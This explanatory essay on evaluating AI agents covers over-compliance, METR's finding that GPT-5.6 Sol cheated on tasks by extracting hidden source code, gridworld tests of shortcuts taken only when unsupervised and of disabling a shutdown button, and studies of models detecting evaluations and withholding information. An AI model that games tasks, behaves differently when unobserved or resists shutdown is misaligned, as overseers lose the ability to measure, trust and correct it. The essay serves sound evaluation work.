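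A good test of how an agent responds to conflict measures whether it notices the conflict, abstains when it should, and asks useful questions. An agent notices conflicts well if it flags most of the contradictory cases and few of the consistent ones. Abstention should also be measured on both kinds of case, because an agent that always abstains gives no wrong answers. For questions, the tester must also check that the agent asks about the disputed point and uses the reply.

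In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or nonsensical. Depending on the model, 58.0% to 98.8% of the responses gave a substantive answer where the model should have asked for clarification, refused or deferred. Telling the models to seek clarification helped only GPT-4.1-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 at first seemed to refuse many prompts in a row, but these runs disappeared when Gupta put each prompt in a separate conversation. The models answered from the prompt alone, so the study doesn't measure how agents handle conflicting documents.

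Whether reinforcement learning helps depends on how the reward treats an admission of doubt. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c and abstaining earns 0. An agent that is right with probability p does best to answer when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, } p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and saying "these sources disagree" earns 0. If wrong answers bring no penalty, the agent should always guess. When two equally credible documents contradict each other, a guess has a 0.5 probability of being correct, so it earns 0.5 on average. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 2, the agent should answer only when the probability of being correct is above two thirds, so in this case it should abstain.

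Experiments on unanswerable questions fit this account. In 2025, Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao found that ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems could cut the rate at which a model declined unanswerable ones by more than 80%. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable largely restored that rate, with little loss of accuracy on the others. The same year, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, though such training doesn't always use reinforcement learning. Neither result is specifically about conflicting documents, but they suggest that an agent needs some training tasks that reward declining to answer.

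### Three scores for one model

Agents that break a task's rules also make their abilities harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

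METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half of the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths t:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success is one half, and β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The result depends on what counts as a success.

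| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. The same ten attempts suggest a horizon below 16 hours, above it or exactly at it, depending on how the evaluator treats cheating.

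The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often the model delivers an honest solution. It may understate what the model could do, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success may overstate the model's ability. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

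The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, though at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

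## What can these tests tell a safety evaluator?

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether successes achieved by cheating counted. If an agent gets credit whether or not it cheats, a single score can't distinguish the two cases. Safety researchers therefore often calculate a second score that measures what the designer wanted and that the agent never receives.

### A score the agent doesn't see

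*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) applies this idea in nine small grid environments. The agent receives a reward R, and the evaluator also calculates a performance score R\*. If R and R\* are identical, the environment tests robustness, which is whether the agent can do the right thing under difficult conditions when its reward fully encourages it. If they differ, the environment tests what the agent does when the designer's reward is incomplete.

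In one robustness environment, the agent crosses a lake of lava by a bridge. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps, then moved the bridge by one cell. The agents could see the new layout, but some ran straight at the lava and others pushed against the same wall until the episode ended. The average scores for the two algorithms were −72.5 and −78.5.

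Another environment tests whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching, as some diesel cars did outside emissions tests. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when. Crossing a yellow tile shortens the route. R deducts 30 points for crossing it only if the supervisor is present, while R\* always deducts them. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

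The gap between R and R\* isn't enough to show whether an agent takes the short cut only when unsupervised. An agent that does so loses nothing in R and an average of 15 points in R\*. An agent that always takes it loses an average of 15 in R and 30 in R\*, so its gap is also 15. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the grids to language models. GPT-5-mini had a gap of 14.7, but it took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there. Evaluators can tell the two kinds of agent apart only by comparing supervised and unsupervised episodes.

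A high R\* can also be misleading. In the shutdown environment, the agent's route crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, and a button elsewhere disables the shutdown. A safe agent leaves the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking left it alone and got a nearly perfect R\*, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown cell for an object to collect. It might have pressed the button if it had understood the situation.

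The language models did badly in the lava environment, where the best of the four averaged −6.5. However, they hadn't first learned the original layout, so their scores may reflect trouble reading a text map rather than adapting to a change. Their prompts also left out the goal. In a boat race that rewards the agent for entering certain cells, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its R\* from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction, so the missing goal explains only part of the failure.

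Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on R. The models' R rose, but their R\* didn't improve and sometimes fell, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one.

Some researchers still use the original grids. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to test a program that overrides an agent's unsafe actions when the environment has changed since training. More evaluations have kept only the second score. ImpossibleBench, for example, counts a passed test as a violation of the specification. RobustRLlib goes further by measuring safety separately from success. R\* combines the two, so an agent that stands still and harms nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

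### What a pass supports

Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists. A pass supports the narrower claim that this version of the agent handled the tested disturbances, at the tested sizes, at roughly the measured rate.

The number of runs limits how low a failure rate the evaluator can claim. If an agent has no failures in n independent runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most

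$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes a thousand runs without a failure, the evaluator can set an upper confidence limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. To show that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs, the evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

This limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose that a share δ of the situations in real use are unlike any that the evaluator tried. If the agent could fail in all of them, its overall failure rate could be as high as

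$$(1-\delta)\,p_{\max}+\delta$$

With δ at 5%, a thousand clean runs give a limit of 5.3%, and a million give 5.0%. Repeating the same test barely lowers this limit, so the evaluator should use extra runs to test new kinds of situation. The agent probably won't fail in every unfamiliar situation, but the test doesn't measure how often it will.

An agent that passes two tests separately may still fail when both disturbances occur together. The robot arm used its camera to recover from a frozen encoder, and its joint sensors to recover from a misaligned camera. Each recovery relied on the sensor that the other test disrupts.

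If there are ten kinds of disturbance, each at four sizes, testing them one at a time takes 41 conditions, including the undisturbed one. Testing every pair adds 720 conditions, which is feasible in a simulator and would include the double sensor fault. Testing every combination would take nearly 9.8 million conditions.

A mathematical proof can cover every disturbance within a range, whereas test runs can only sample them. But the proof for the Pong agent doesn't cover brightness changes beyond the stated limit or a picture that arrives late. Xu and colleagues add that finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard for a general uncertainty set, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers therefore choose sets that make the calculation manageable, and these may not match the faults a robot encounters in a warehouse.

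The claim also stops applying when the agent changes. For a language-model agent, this includes changes to its instructions or tools as well as its network. Rewording the instructions changed whether Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed a shutdown, so a result for one set of instructions is poor evidence about another.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or help keep an electricity supply safe. Article 15, as adopted in 2024 and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". This covers problems inside the system and in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions, and the robot arm's spare sensors are one example.

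Conflicting sensor readings seem to fall under "inconsistencies". Ambiguous observations fit less obviously, since a corner can look the same on two floors without any error or fault. A separate paragraph of the article covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail.

Article 15 doesn't specify which disturbances to test, how large they should be or what counts as a pass. But Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system, so a customer should be able to learn what the provider tested.

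These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and electricity supply. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, it postponed them until 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the change, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date for Annex III.

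European standards should eventually specify how to test for robustness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write harmonised standards on subjects that include robustness. A system that meets a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

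DIN, the German standards body, lists robustness as Part 5 of a planned standard, EN 18229, with a start date of 4 August 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy separately as Part 4. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), which looks ambitious for a robustness project that began in August.

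Another draft standard, on cybersecurity, covers attacks. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page gives its publication date as 12 January 2027. An evaluator who tests false sensor readings may need both standards, because a broken sensor or an attacker could produce the same reading.

In the meantime, evaluators can use the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists as published. But checking the network inside an agent is not enough, since small errors can build up over a long series of actions.

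### When the agent suspects a test

An evaluator usually assumes that the agent will behave in real use as it did in the test. The gridworld agent could see whether a supervisor was present. A language-model agent has to infer whether it is being tested from clues, such as company files that contain only what the task needs. The test is an ambiguous input because the same files could belong to a test or a real job.

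In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models whether recorded interactions came from evaluations or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's area under the curve was 0.83, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a simple human baseline reached 0.92.

An agent that recognizes tests imperfectly can still distort their results. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests, and it classifies each kind correctly 80% of the time. It will break the rule in 2% of tests and 8% of real tasks.

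In a 2025 study, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The improvement could therefore be smaller in real use.

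The same year, Anthropic reported that about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included statements by the model that it might be in a test. In early 2026, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's output in preliminary tests had mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo expected to learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

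Counting such remarks is a rough measure, because a model can mention a test without changing its behaviour, or infer that it may be in a test without writing this down. An evaluator can get better evidence by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the agent's behaviour, as in the supervisor environment. However, the versions without obvious signs may still contain signs that the evaluator hasn't noticed. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, which could take place during real use and so avoid an artificial setting.

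The opposite mistake, taking a real system for a simulated one, can cause direct harm. Suppose an agent has practised on 10,000 simulated systems and no real ones. It puts the odds that the next system is real at 1 to 10,001, by the rule used earlier for the coin beside the wall. If it then sees something 100 times more likely on a real system than on a simulated one, it raises the probability to only about 1%. Its reasoning would be sound given its experience, but an action that is harmless in an exercise could damage someone's property.

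In the shutdown experiments, agents could check whether a request was genuine. An evaluator can't offer a similar check on whether a task is a test, because an agent that behaves differently in tests would then always know when to do so. It is safer to give the agent a list of the systems it may access, and to have that limit apply whether or not systems outside the list are real. The evaluator also has to isolate the test from outside systems in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

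### Does it help to read the agent's beliefs?

An evaluator who can read an agent's beliefs doesn't have to infer everything from its actions. If an agent in the Tiger problem opens the wrong door, its belief shows whether it misjudged where the tiger was or judged correctly and chose badly. In the test with two microphones, the evaluator could see that the agent was overconfident before it opened a door. de Vries adds that a Bayesian designer has to state the model's prior assumptions, which other methods often leave implicit. The evaluator can check these stated assumptions before the test starts.

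This is a good reason to prefer an agent with explicit beliefs, but not specifically an active inference agent, because a reward-maximising planner for a POMDP keeps the same kind of belief. An active inference agent that learns its model from images may also have internal variables that nobody can identify, which makes its beliefs much harder to interpret.

An evaluator who reads only an agent's beliefs can also miss a fault. The agent that tracked the cart could hold the same belief whether or not its two sensors agreed, so the belief alone would give no reason to suspect the sensors. The prediction errors do reveal the conflict, so the agent should record them too.

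Large beliefs also need a summary, because a belief about 20 separate yes-or-no facts can require more than a million probabilities, one for each combination. Language models can describe an agent's beliefs in plain sentences. However, *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) found that such explanations of an active inference agent failed to flag corrupted observations. An operator would do better with an alarm on the prediction errors, like the robot arm's, than with the explanation alone.

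### What to ask for in a robustness report

"The robot is robust to sensor faults" is too vague for an evaluator to check. A more useful statement about an imaginary warehouse robot would be "Version 3.2, with learning switched off, completed 297 of 300 simulated deliveries with one frozen wheel sensor. All three failures were collisions." The evaluator can then calculate that the failure rate in those conditions is probably below about 2.6% and ask whether the collisions would have hurt anyone.

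The report should list everything that could change the result, including the software, sensors, instructions and tools, and specify which changes would require a new test. It should give results for each disturbance at several sizes, explain why the developer expects these disturbances in real use, and list any others the developer considered but didn't test. If the developer tested only single faults, the report should state this, and the evaluator should ask for tests of the pairs of faults most likely to defeat the agent's backup.

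A test report should give separate figures for task success and safety, and show results for the worst conditions alongside the average. An evaluator should also ask how many agents the developer trained, how many runs each one completed, and whether an attacker could adapt to the finished agent. For conflicting inputs, the report should give both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For ambiguous inputs, it should describe whether the agent looks for more information, asks for clarification, stops or guesses, and the consequences of each choice.

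For a language-model agent, the evaluator should ask for evidence of whether the agent recognised the test and, if so, whether that changed its behaviour. If an agent has explicit beliefs, the test report should compare them with the truth and include the prediction errors.

The report should say who can stop the agent after a failure in real use, how quickly they can do it, and whether anyone has tried. The evaluator should also get the records of individual failures, because three collisions at the same doorway need a different fix from three in different places, although both give a score of 297 out of 300.
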